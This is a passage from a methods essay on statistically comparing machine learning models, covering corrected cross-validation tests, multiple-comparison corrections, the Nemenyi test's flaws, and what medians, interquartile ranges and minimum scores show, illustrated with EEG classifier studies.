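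Three foundation models were significantly better than EEGNet, which averaged 64.7%. As a more cautious check, the same test can be applied to the ten dataset means, using the published averages. The p-values in the last column are not adjusted for the number of models.

| Model | Average balanced accuracy | Result with 100 fold pairs | Datasets won and lost against EEGNet | p-value from 10 dataset means |
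|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroRVQ | 70.7% | Significantly better | 9 won, 0 lost, 1 tied | 0.004 |
| REVE | 68.8% | Significantly better | 8 won, 2 lost | 0.049 |
| CBraMod | 67.2% | Significantly better | 5 won, 5 lost | 0.23 |

NeuroRVQ's advantage doesn't depend on treating the folds as independent. CBraMod's might, since it lost to EEGNet on half the datasets, though its wins were larger than its losses. The contrast arises partly because the dataset means address a different question, whether a model would win on new tasks. CBraMod could still be better on average over these ten. Ten also overstates the number of independent tasks, because three use recordings from one group of people and two use recordings from another.

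### How much the corrected test can detect

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, provide the best recent evidence on how well cross-validation works on small datasets. They drew small samples from large public datasets and ran cross-validation on each sample as if no other data existed. They then used a large part of the remaining data to measure how well each trained model actually performed.

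Eve and colleagues' main finding is that repeated splitting works better than many researchers assume. They measure the benefit by how much larger the test set of a single split would need to be to give the same precision. On real data, 20 splits were worth a test set up to about 11 times as large. If Nadeau and Bengio's value for ρ were right, the benefit could not exceed a factor of five, because each test set held 20% of the data. The comparison is inexact because Eve and colleagues removed the variation in the trained models' true performance, but it suggests that the correction often assumes too much correlation.

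They then applied the corrected t-test to three neural networks that detect cancer in images of tissue samples. The datasets ranged from 30 to 800 images, and each comparison had 50 runs. When they compared each network with itself, the test gave false positives less than 3% of the time on average. This was below the 5% target, so the test was valid but conservative.

The corrected test had very little power. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the much larger set of held-out images showed that one network was really better. With 20 splits, the test never detected the difference in nine of those 14. Only two comparisons, both on the largest datasets, reached a power of about 30%.

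Adding splits did not help, because the factor 1/J + n₂/n₁ never falls below n₂/n₁. In this study that ratio was 0.25, so with 20 splits the mean difference had to be about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the differences to be significant. Repeated splitting made the estimates more precise, but the formula barely accounts for that.

Cross-validation often ranked the networks correctly even when the tests found no significant difference. On datasets of 500 images, 20-split cross-validation placed the weakest of the three networks below both others in all 50 runs, but each of those differences was significant under the corrected test in only 10% of runs. This is the best argument for publishing a cross-validated ranking without a significant result. It is separate from the argument about invalid tests, because the corrected test was valid but too weak to detect these differences reliably.

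Other rankings in the same study were much less reliable. Eve and colleagues compared two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on predicting the star ratings of reviews. With 3,000 training reviews, BERT had a slightly but significantly higher mean accuracy, because XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed to learn. Cross-validation with 20 splits ranked BERT first in only 56% of runs. A reader who saw one ranking from each experiment could not tell which would recur in nearly every repeat and which was close to chance.

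A corrected interval would at least show the reader how uncertain the comparison is. It would often be wide, which is accurate when one model has a small lead on data from 290 people. Researchers who find it too cautious can explain why they expect a lower correlation between folds and report the result under both assumptions.

### Medians and interquartile ranges are affected too

Cross-validation folds are still dependent when a researcher leaves out the significance test. The correlation isn't a problem if the researcher reports a median and an IQR only to describe 100 training runs, but readers usually want to know how the models would perform on new patients.

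The median then looks more precise than it is. If TransformEEG's 100 baseline scores were independent and roughly normal, an IQR of 6.37 points would imply a standard error of about 0.6 points for the median. If they carry only as much information as eight independent scores, as the correction assumes, the standard error is about 2 points. Pairing the scores of two architectures would reduce the uncertainty about the gap between them, but readers cannot calculate by how much from a table of separate medians.

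The IQR has a similar problem, since luck that affects every fold doesn't add to the spread between them. For normal scores with an average correlation of 0.1, the expected IQR would be only about 5% narrower than the spread over independent datasets. Judging whether TransformEEG's IQR of 6.37 is reliably smaller than ShallowNet's 8.95 is much harder, because both come from the same ten groups of people. Levene's test would have given a misleading p-value for that gap because it treats the scores as independent, and a reader who compares the two IQRs by eye, as if each summarised 100 separate experiments, makes the same mistake.

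## Multiple comparisons among models and settings

A results table with eight models allows 28 pairwise comparisons. Even if the folds were independent and every test were valid, testing all 28 would probably produce some false positives. Some researchers see this as a reason not to test at all. The survival-model study, for example, reported Bayesian intervals because it made several paired comparisons.

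### How false alarms accumulate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one Type I error in a set of tests. Suppose all the null hypotheses are true and a researcher runs k independent tests at the 5% level. The probability that none of them gives a false alarm is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so

family-wise error rate = 1 − 0.95^k

| Comparisons among eight models | Tests | Rate if the tests are independent | Rate if the eight scores are independent |
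|---|---|---|---|
| One model against each of the others | 7 | 30% | 23% |
| Every pair | 28 | 76% | 51% |

The tests are not independent, because they share models. If model A has a lucky score, it looks better than several rivals at once, so false alarms tend to come in groups. Fewer studies therefore have any false alarms than if the tests were independent, but the average for all 28 pairs is still 28 × 0.05, or 1.4 per study. The last column allows for this dependence, assuming that the eight scores are independent, normally distributed and equally precise.

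### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. A level of 0.05 becomes 0.0071 for seven comparisons and 0.00179 for 28. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, prove that this limits the risk of any false rejection. If M₀ of the M null hypotheses are true, each true one has a probability of at most 0.05/M of being rejected. The probability of rejecting at least one of them is therefore at most M₀ × 0.05/M, which cannot exceed 0.05. Williams notes that the correction does not require independent tests.

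Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, introduced a method that can reject more hypotheses than the Bonferroni correction with the same protection against false positives. The researcher sorts the p-values from M comparisons from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/M, the next with 0.05/(M − 1), and so on, rejecting each hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its limit.

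| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 |
| 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 0.030 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 |
| 0.200 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| 0.600 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni gives one significant difference and Holm gives four. Holm's limits are looser, but they still keep the probability of rejecting any true null hypothesis at or below 5%. If three of the seven null hypotheses are true, for example, the procedure can reject at most the four false ones before it first rejects a true one, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05/3. The probability that any of the three true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 5%.

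Both corrections reduce power. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has 54% power after a Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons and 37% after a correction for 28.

With few scores, the power can fall to zero. Suppose two models each have ten scores, one for each test group, and are compared with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Under the null hypothesis, each of the ten differences is equally likely to be positive or negative, so there are 1,024 equally likely patterns of signs. The most extreme result, one model winning all ten groups, accounts for two of these patterns, one for each possible winner. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/1,024, or 0.00195, which is above the limit of 0.00179 for 28 pairs. Even if a model won every test group by 20 points, the difference would not count as significant. Holm's procedure doesn't help, because it compares the smallest p-value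 with the same limit.

Small changes to the plan would remove this obstacle. Adding an eleventh score would halve the smallest possible p-value. Comparing one model with seven rivals would raise the limit to 0.0071. A model can meet that limit by winning all ten groups, or by winning nine and losing the other by the smallest or second-smallest of the ten margins.

Other corrections are also less strict than Bonferroni. *Letting Go of Multiplicity Control* (2021), a set of lecture slides, describes Bonferroni as extremely conservative for correlated tests such as pairwise comparisons. García and Herrera (2008) proposed more powerful procedures for comparing every pair of classifiers. The slides also describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of significant results that are false. This procedure compares the second-smallest of 28 p-values with 0.05 × 2/28, or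 0.0036, so two pairs with the minimum p-value of 0.00195 would both be significant.

### Choosing a winner without a test

The case against significance testing with eight models and ten scores each is that uncorrected tests on every pair find at least one false difference in about half of all studies of equally good models, while tests with the usual corrections cannot detect any difference. On this view, the researcher might as well publish the scores and let readers judge.

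This is a good objection to testing all 28 pairs with ten scores, but leaving out the tests does not remove the problem. Savitz and Olshan (1998) titled a reply on this subject *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, and a table of scores does describe the data without adjustment. But a researcher who bolds the highest score has selected one result out of eight, and readers will expect that model to do as well again.

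Suppose eight models all have a true accuracy of 75%, and their measured scores vary independently with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of eight values from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the second highest is 0.85 above it. The winner's score therefore averages about 77.8%, which is 2.8 points too high, and it leads the runner-up by an average of 1.1 points. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. Computing a p-value does not change it, but without any measure of uncertainty the reader has no warning of it.

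TransformEEG's median was 0.73 points above ShallowNet's. The study's eight networks are clearly not all equal, since their medians range from 69% to 78%, but the top three could be. Luck shared by all three, such as an easy set of test people, would not affect the lead. If the remaining luck gave each median a standard error of 0.9 points, the best of three equal networks would lead the second by about 0.73 points on average. A standard error that large is plausible, because TransformEEG's median had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across the three seeds.

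### One hundred augmentation settings per model

The number of models in a table can be much smaller than the number of results the researchers chose from. To pick a data augmentation for each architecture, Del Pup and colleagues tried ten alterations of the recordings, alone and in pairs, which made 100 settings. They ran nested cross-validation for each setting, with ten outer and five inner folds to save time. They then scored each setting by multiplying the relative rise in median balanced accuracy by the relative fall in its interquartile range, and chose the setting with the highest score. A setting got zero unless it improved both.

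The balanced accuracies in this formula came from the outer test folds, so the recordings used to measure the networks' performance had already influenced how the researchers chose to train them. Nested cross-validation kept each test group out of the training and early stopping of individual networks, but it could not prevent this leak, which happened when the researchers compared the finished runs.

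If 100 settings were equally good and their medians had independent errors of 1 point, the one with the best score would look 2.5 points better than it was. The real errors are correlated because every setting uses the same people, so the effect should be smaller. The researchers ran the chosen setting again for the final comparison, with ten inner folds instead of five, which allows a rough check.

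| Architecture | Median in search | Median in final run | IQR in search | IQR in final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xEEGNet | 76.08 | 75.01 | 6.86 | 7.90 |
| EEGNet | 75.69 | 77.18 | 6.05 | 6.71 |
| ShallowNet | 80.40 | 78.85 | 8.02 | 12.12 |
| ATCNet | 75.18 | 77.07 | 5.85 | 9.43 |
| EEGConformer | 79.27 | 77.62 | 5.60 | 9.23 |
| DeepConvNet | 75.69 | 74.07 | 7.85 | 8.81 |
| EEGResNet | 74.18 | 73.49 | 6.26 | 7.56 |

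All seven IQRs were wider in the final run, by 2.2 points on average, and five of the seven medians were lower. The change in the number of inner folds does not explain this well, because the same architectures without augmentation, which involved no selection, had four narrower and three wider IQRs in the final run. The winner's curse would produce this pattern. Some of the luck probably remains in the final scores, because the final run tested the same 290 people.

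When describing the search, the researchers give TransformEEG's IQRs as 6.4 without augmentation and 6.0 with it. These match the IQRs in the final comparison, so they provide no separate check. All eight architectures had the same number of attempts, so the search was fair in that sense, and there is no clear reason to think it favoured TransformEEG. However, it made the augmented scores less trustworthy as forecasts for new patients. The search did not affect the baseline ranking, although the researchers had also used cross-validated scores to choose the window length from 20 combinations.

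A correction for 28 pairs would not account for any of this, because it covers only the models in the final table. A better remedy is to choose the augmentation separately for each outer fold, using only that fold's validation scores. This would have required no extra training, because every network in the search already had a validation set. The researchers took the same precaution when they adjusted the diagnostic threshold.

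### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

When researchers compare several algorithms over several datasets, they often begin with one test for the whole table. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended the Friedman test for this purpose. It ranks the m algorithms on each of the n datasets and adds up each algorithm's ranks to get a total Rᵢ. If the algorithms are equally good, every total should be close to n(m + 1)/2. The test statistic measures how far the totals depart from this value:

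S = 12 / [n m(m + 1)] × Σ [Rᵢ − n(m + 1)/2]²

The p-value comes from the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. A small p-value is evidence that the algorithms differ somewhere, without showing which ones. The usual follow-up is the Nemenyi test, which calls two algorithms different if their mean ranks are further apart than

critical difference = q √[m(m + 1) / (6n)]

where q grows with the number of algorithms to allow for all the pairs. For eight algorithms q is 3.03, so with ten datasets the mean ranks must differ by at least 3.3. The largest possible difference is 7.

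In *TabArena*, a regularly updated benchmark of models for tabular data, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) used both tests to compare 16 models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. They always found a top group of models with no significant differences between them, which included at least one neural network and one method based on gradient-boosted decision trees.

The main leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses into a score, and gives a 95% interval for each. On the version covering all the models, RealMLP leads TabM by 1,569 to 1,552, and both intervals extend more than 20 points in each direction. A 17-point gap means RealMLP should beat TabM about 52% of the time. Readers can see, even without the Nemenyi test, that first place means little here.

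A serious weakness of the Nemenyi test is that its result for two algorithms can depend on which others are in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows this with examples. The first compares the accuracies of five algorithms on 20 datasets, where a rank of 5 is best.

| Algorithm | Accuracy on datasets 1–10 | Accuracy on datasets 11–20 | Mean rank |
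|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 2.0 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 3.5 |
| C | 55% | 45% | 1.5 |
| D | 60% | 85% | 3.5 |
| E | 65% | 90% | 4.5 |

Algorithms A and B have the same average accuracy, and each beats the other on ten datasets by the same margin. If a researcher compares only these two, the p-value is 1. If the comparison also includes algorithms C, D and E, B is significantly better than A, because their mean ranks differ by 1.5 and the critical difference is about 1.4. The mean ranks differ because C, D and E come between A and B when B wins, but not when A wins.

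This could easily happen by accident. Suppose a researcher compares a new algorithm and three weaker variants of it with an older rival, and the new algorithm and the rival each win half the datasets. When the rival wins, it ranks one place ahead of the new algorithm. When the new algorithm wins, its variants may also beat the rival, which then ranks four places behind. In that case, including the variants makes the new algorithm's average rank 1.5 places better than the rival's, even though the two won equally often.

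Extra algorithms can also hide a real difference. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, the sign test detected the difference between two algorithms 94% of the time. After they added three much better algorithms, the mean-ranks test detected it less than 5% of the time, because the gap between the two algorithms' ranks stayed the same while the variance in the test's formula became five times as large. Very weak baselines have the same effect. With 51 datasets, increasing the pool from 14 models to 16 by adding two that always come last raises the critical difference from 2.8 to 3.2 ranks. A non-significant Nemenyi result among the top models is therefore poor evidence that they perform equally well.

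The problem appears with real classifiers too. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a more elaborate version called hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets. They added each of the ten possible pairs of the other five classifiers in their study to the comparison, and the difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes was significant with seven of those pairs. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 in every case, because it uses only the scores of naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes.

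They recommend the Wilcoxon test or the sign test for each pair, with a correction for the number of pairs. The result then still depends on how many other algorithms the researcher included, but no longer on how well they performed. The result is also easier to check by hand. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) describes a faulty implementation of the Nemenyi test in a published benchmark. A reader noticed that one method had a worse rank score than another despite a higher mean, and confirmed from the published raw data that the method had scored higher on all three products in question.

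### When a correction is unnecessary

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that a correction for multiple comparisons is necessary when one significant result among several would be enough to support a claim. A claim about a single comparison needs no correction, however many other tests are in the same paper, because those tests do not change that comparison's 5% false-alarm rate.

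For a model that the researchers proposed in advance, this gives three cases:

| Claim | Results that would support it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| It beats ShallowNet | A significant lead over ShallowNet | None |
| It beats at least one of seven rivals | Any significant lead | Needed |
| It beats all seven rivals | Seven significant leads | None |

To claim that a new model beats all its rivals, researchers need a significant result against each one at the 5% level. If the model is actually no better than one of them, the researchers will make a false claim only if the test against that rival gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. "Our model outperforms the state of the art" is usually a claim of this kind. More rivals make it harder to support, because one close competitor is enough to rule it out, but they do not increase the risk of a false claim. Researchers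 therefore cannot use the number of models as a reason not to test such a claim.

Rubin also thinks that a corrected set of tests supports only the joint claim that at least one difference exists. Frane disagrees, because the Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so researchers can make a claim about each one. Frane is right about the mathematics, but how the results are reported matters more in practice. Rubin's reasoning is sensible if a paper reports all 28 comparisons with equal emphasis. If the abstract mentions only the two that were significant, however, the false-alarm rate among those selected results can be far above 5%.

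Some epidemiologists oppose any correction for multiple comparisons. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, objects to the "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He argues that nature follows regular laws and that scientists who correct for chance will miss important findings. He would rather they explore leads that may prove wrong. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that a correction makes the meaning of one finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. It recommends that they instead describe which tests they ran and why.

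These arguments are strongest when researchers report every comparison and someone will test the promising results further. They are weaker for neural networks, because random seeds and data splits can produce differences by chance, and few readers will retrain eight networks to check whether the best result was due to chance.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, also doubt that true differences are ever exactly zero. They worry more about getting the direction of an effect wrong or exaggerating its size. Their solution is a multilevel model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. If the estimates are equally precise, the model shrinks each difference by the same factor:

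adjusted difference = observed difference × σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_y²)

Here σ_θ is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ_y is the standard error of each estimate. When the estimates vary only slightly more than expected by chance, the factor is close to zero and the winner's lead almost disappears.

Gelman and colleagues tested ordinary uncorrected comparisons and a multilevel model in 1,000 simulations of a coaching programme in eight schools, which give 28 pairs. The true effects varied much less than the estimates. The uncorrected comparisons found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right direction. They write that the ordinary method would clearly need a correction here. The "usually"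 in their title therefore depends on using the multilevel model, and does not justify reporting eight unadjusted scores.

For TransformEEG, the eight baseline medians have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If each had an independent standard error of 2 points, the shrinkage factor would be about 0.65, and the lead over ShallowNet would shrink from 0.73 to 0.47 points. TransformEEG would still be first, because shrinking all scores by the same factor keeps their order.

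Williams cites Gelman and colleagues to support Bayesian comparisons between a reference model and each alternative. His method sets a range of differences that count as too small to matter, which gives some protection against treating a trivial lead as important. But he analyses each pair separately and leaves a joint model of all the algorithms to future work, so his method lacks the shrinkage across algorithms that made correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary in the simulations.

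### Naming one comparison in advance

A researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing one primary comparison before seeing the results. Pawitan and Sjölander illustrate this with a cancer drug trial that measured ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, for an index of how well patients could function, was 0.007. Correcting for ten comparisons by multiplying it by ten gives 0.07, which is not significant. If the researchers had declared the index their main interest before collecting the data, they would have needed no correction, even if no earlier evidence supported that choice.

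Here too, a p-value depends on the researchers' intentions. Pawitan and Sjölander imagine a second team that studies only this index and asks for the data. That team could report a significant result from the same numbers. It is also unclear which tests belong in one family, since researchers could avoid a correction by splitting their results into several papers. Naming a primary comparison prevents researchers from choosing the comparison because of its result, which is the main practical danger, although it does not resolve the philosophical question.

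Del Pup and colleagues could have named ShallowConvNet as the main rival. It was an obvious choice because it had come first on the Parkinson's task under nested cross-validation in their earlier study of data partitioning. They could also have specified the measure, the seeds and the smallest lead that would matter. That one comparison would then keep the full 5% limit, and they could present the other 27 pairs as exploratory. If they were mainly interested in consistency, they could have used the difference in IQR as the primary measure, but they would still have needed a method that allows for overlapping folds.

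*Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises researchers to decide at the start whether a project is exploratory or confirmatory. It warns against the hypothesis "our method is better", which is too vague to test, and asks researchers to specify where, how and why a method works. It also recommends giving every method the same tuning budget.

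Advance declarations are harder to verify in machine learning than in medicine. A drug trial has no results when its organisers register it, but anyone can download a public benchmark and try 100 settings before writing down a plan. A declaration is most convincing when the test data are new, such as recordings from a hospital that contributed nothing to the model's development.

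## What medians, interquartile ranges and minimum scores can show

Researchers who don't run a significance test still have to describe their scores. Del Pup and colleagues gave the median, interquartile range (IQR) and minimum of 100 balanced accuracies, and TransformEEG had the best value for all three in the baseline comparison. Many researchers report less. *Supervised machine learning for microbiomics* (2024), a review of studies that make predictions from communities of microbes, found 57 with a usable estimate of performance. In 33 of them, the researchers gave an average but no measure of spread. Of 74 studies that compared models, 11 included a significance test.

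### The median

A few extreme runs barely change the median. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026), a study of algorithms that search for new molecules, reports medians over 20 runs for this reason. If 19 runs find moderately good molecules and one finds an exceptional one, that run raises the mean substantially but not the median.

The same property makes the median a poor guide to how often a method fails. Suppose TransformEEG's baseline scores were roughly normal, and 20 of the 100 networks had instead failed to learn and scored 50%. The mean would fall by about 5.7 points but the median by only about 1.5, even though a clinic that trained one network would have a one-in-five chance of getting a useless one.

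The median is also less precise than the mean when scores are normally distributed. Its standard error is about 25% larger, so matching the mean's precision takes about 57% more independent scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), a study of programs that learn by trial and error, drew 100,000 random sets of runs from 100 runs of an algorithm and recalculated the median score for each set. Published medians, which came from 5 to 20 runs, were often far too high or too low, and the uncertainty was still substantial with 50 runs. The average of the middle half of the scores had much narrower confidence intervals than the median.

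A less familiar problem arises when a researcher compares two medians. Suppose models A and B have these scores on the same three splits:

| Split | A | B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 79 | −1 |
| 3 | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| Median | 80 | 79 | 5 |

A's median is 1 point higher, but B scored higher on two of the three splits, and the median paired difference favours B by 5 points. This cannot happen with means, because the difference between two means equals the mean of the paired differences. The BMJ's *Middling differences* (2016) gives a medical example where coughs last a median of 15 days under each of two treatments, but the median difference is 1 day.

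The median paired difference is closer to what most researchers mean by "better" than the difference between medians, because it compares the models on the same data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a test of this paired difference, as Zeng and colleagues explain. TransformEEG's lead over ShallowNet is only a difference between medians, so readers cannot tell whether TransformEEG did better on most of the 100 splits or whether the median paired difference was in its favour.

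### The interquartile range

The IQR is easy to mistake for a margin of error. *High Incorrect Use of the Standard Error of the Mean (SEM)*, a survey of articles in cardiovascular journals, explains that standard deviations, ranges and IQRs describe how much the observations vary, while a confidence interval expresses how precisely a study has estimated a value for the whole population. Collecting more independent scores makes the estimate more precise but leaves the IQR about the same size.

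In nested cross-validation, the IQR also combines two kinds of variation. Some test groups contain people who are harder to diagnose, and some networks turn out badly because of how they were trained. Suppose a researcher trains two architectures three times for each of three test groups:

| Test group | Scores of architecture A | Scores of architecture B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 70, 70 | 70, 80, 90 |
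| 2 | 80, 80, 80 | 70, 80, 90 |
| 3 | 90, 90, 90 | 70, 80, 90 |

Architectures A and B have the same median (80), IQR (20) and minimum (70), but they have different problems. A's scores depend only on who is in the test group, so its developers should find out what makes group 1 difficult. B's scores depend only on luck in training, and averaging the predictions of several networks might help.

A network's score can depend heavily on how the data are divided for training and validation. In their data-partitioning study, Del Pup and colleagues compared networks tested on the same people but trained and validated on different divisions of everyone else. ShallowConvNet's best and worst scores on a test group usually differed by less than 20 points. For T-ResNet, the largest of the four networks, the gap exceeded 40 points on the Parkinson's task. When the researchers tested one person at a time,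 the training sets for that person differed by only one individual, yet the scores sometimes covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

*Run, Forest, Run?* (2020), a study of prediction in software engineering, compares changing the seed with changing the data split and finds that scores varied less when only the seed changed. Across 100 ways of dividing the data into folds, one performance measure, which runs from 0 to 1, sometimes varied by more than 0.4 on the same dataset. Researchers with 100 nested scores could report the two parts of the variation separately, without training more models, by giving the spread of the ten group medians and the typical spread within a group.

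The IQR also depends on the size of the test groups, because an average over fewer people varies more. When Del Pup and colleagues reduced their sample from 290 people to 81, the test groups shrank from about 29 people to about 8, and the IQRs of the seven architectures that still learned doubled on average. If all the variation came from differences between the people tested, the smaller test groups alone would multiply the spread by √(290/81), or 1.9. The wider IQRs are therefore weak evidence that the networks themselves had become less consistent, although the researchers took them as a sign that such networks need training data from more people.

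A model can also have a small IQR because it is consistently bad. DeepConvNet had the smallest IQR on the 81 people, at 0.64 points, while the next smallest was 13.65. It also had the smallest range between the 1st and 99th percentiles. Its median balanced accuracy was 50.09%, because most of its networks had learned nothing, and a network that gives everyone the same diagnosis scores exactly 50%. Del Pup and colleagues sensibly disregarded this result.

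A small interquartile range (IQR) supports a claim that a model is consistent, but consistency is useful only if the typical score is good enough. Among the 20 combinations of window length and overlap that the researchers tried, TransformEEG's smallest IQR, 3.99 points, occurred with its lowest median, 72.85%.

Even as a measure of consistency, the IQR leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. Data augmentation changed two of the networks in opposite ways:

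| Network | IQR before | IQR after | 1st–99th percentile range before | 1st–99th percentile range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowNet | 8.95 | 12.12 | 29.90 | 25.81 |
| EEGNet | 7.32 | 6.71 | 24.90 | 35.44 |

With augmentation, ShallowNet's interquartile range widened while the gap between its lowest and highest scores narrowed, and the reverse happened for EEGNet. Whether augmentation made either network more consistent depends on which matters more to the user, ordinary runs or rare bad ones.

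### The minimum

In medicine, a rare bad result can matter more than a typical one, which is a reason to report the minimum score. But the minimum comes from a single run, and it tends to fall as researchers add runs, because each extra run is another chance of a bad score.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest of several independent normal values. It is 3.078 standard deviations for 10 values and 5.015 for 100. Half of that distance lies on each side of the mean, by symmetry (Cook, 2022, *Order statistics for normal distributions*). The last column applies this to a model with a mean of 78% and a standard deviation of 5 points.

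| Number of scores | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean | Expected minimum in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 70.3% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 66.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 65.5% |

A researcher who ran 100 splits would therefore report a minimum about five points lower than one who ran ten, for the same model. All eight architectures in the TransformEEG study had 100 runs, so their minimums can be compared fairly with each other, but not with the minimum from an ordinary ten-fold study.

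Even when models have equal numbers of runs, the minimum is imprecise. For 100 independent normal scores, its standard error is about 0.43 standard deviations, more than three times that of the median. One poor run lowered TransformEEG's minimum after augmentation by almost seven points.

With 100 scores, the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles also depends on only a few of them. Under the default rule in much statistical software, the 1st percentile of 100 scores is almost exactly the second-lowest score, so the range almost entirely leaves out the worst run. This probably explains how TransformEEG could have the narrowest range of the eight networks after augmentation, 16.05 points, despite its one poor run.

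A minimum score can disprove a claim of reliability. For example, a single score of 64.5% refutes the claim that a TransformEEG network always scores above 70%. Future scores could still fall below the minimum. If a new score comes from the same process as 100 earlier ones, it has a 1 in 101 chance of being the lowest so far. But the study had only ten test groups, so the chance that the average score on a new group of similar people would be lower than on all ten is closer to 1 in 11. These data aren't enough to calculate the chance for patients at another hospital.

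The minimum over splits is also a poor guide to the worst result for an individual patient, because each score averages over many people. When Del Pup and colleagues tested one person at a time in the earlier study, some people's scores were close to zero, meaning the network almost always misdiagnosed them. A test group with a respectable balanced accuracy could include several such people.

### Leading on all three at once

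A model's lead seems more convincing when it holds on the median, the IQR and the minimum than when it holds on only one of them. How much more convincing depends on how often a model would lead on all three by chance.

If eight models are interchangeable, each is equally likely to lead on the median, the interquartile range or the minimum score. If these three summaries are independent, a given model leads on all three with probability (1/8)³, or 1/512, and the probability that some model does so is 8/512, or 1/64. If the summaries always agree, the model that leads on one leads on all three, so the probability that some model does so is 1.

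| Relationship between the summaries | Probability for one model named in advance | Probability that some model does it |
|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 1/512 | 1/64 |
| IQR and minimum always agree, median independent | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| All three always agree | 1/8 | 1 |

The middle row allows for the tendency of models with less variable scores to have higher minimums. Researchers proposing a new model can use the column for a model named in advance if they also chose the three summaries in advance. The probability in that column cannexceed 1/8, because the model must at least lead on the median. The joint lead is therefore some evidence against all eight models being interchangeable.

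If a new model is judged better when it leads on all three summaries, the false-alarm rate is unknown until someone simulates it. A researcher could estimate the rate by shuffling the models' names within each test group, keeping each model's ten scores together, and counting how often the new model leads on all three. The estimate would be approximate, because shuffling each group separately removes the dependence between groups. The procedure would also be a significance test, which Del Pup and colleagues wanted to avoid.

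Even a convincing result would show only that the models differ in some way. Suppose TransformEEG's scores are less variable than those of its rivals but typically no higher. It would then usually have the smallest IQR and often the highest minimum. It could also have the highest median by chance, with a probability of about one in three if the top three models have equal typical scores. The reruns fit this explanation, since TransformEEG kept its lead on spread with every seed but lost its lead on the median with two of them.

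Reporting more summaries also makes it more likely that a model will lead on at least one of them by chance. If eight models are equally good, each has a 33% chance of leading on at least one of three independent summaries. A lead is therefore weak evidence when the researcher chose which summary to emphasise after seeing the results.

A flawed procedure can improve every summary at once, so a model's lead on all of them doesn't rule out such a flaw. In the data-partitioning study, Del Pup and colleagues considered what would happen if someone picked the best-scoring validation split for each test person. DeepConvNet would have had a median of 100% and an IQR of 0.6 points on the Parkinson's task, making it look both accurate and extremely consistent.

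### Win rates, effect sizes and breakdown points

Researchers can describe a comparison more fully without running a test. Oh argues that when researchers claim superiority, readers expect the improvement to be meaningful, consistent across tasks and stable. These expectations correspond to the three checks that the nine-column example passed earlier.

For each dataset i, let δᵢ be A's lead over B, with the sign chosen so that a positive value favours A. The measures for k datasets are

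effect size d = mean of the δᵢ / standard deviation of the δᵢ

win rate = number of datasets with δᵢ > 0, divided by k

breakdown point = smallest number of datasets whose removal ends A's lead, divided by k

To pass the three checks, the model with the better mean must exceed 0.2, 60% and 20% respectively. Oh calls a comparison fragile if the model fails any check, and a leaderboard's fragility rate is the share of its model pairs that are fragile.

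If the three splits in the earlier example were three datasets, B would pass every check even though A has the higher median. B would lead A by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.46, which gives an effect size of 0.87. Its win rate would be 67%. B would still lead if one of the two datasets it wins were removed, but not if both were, so its breakdown point would also be 67%.

Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models on each. The forecasting benchmark had only 14 models available, so Oh compared every pair of those. The last column gives the share of pairs with a p-value below 0.05 in a Wilcoxon test, without correction for multiple comparisons.

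| Leaderboard | Field | Datasets or tasks | Fragile pairs | Wilcoxon p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Language models, exam subjects | 57 | 39% | 75% |
| Open VLM | Vision and language | 29 | 42% | 64% |
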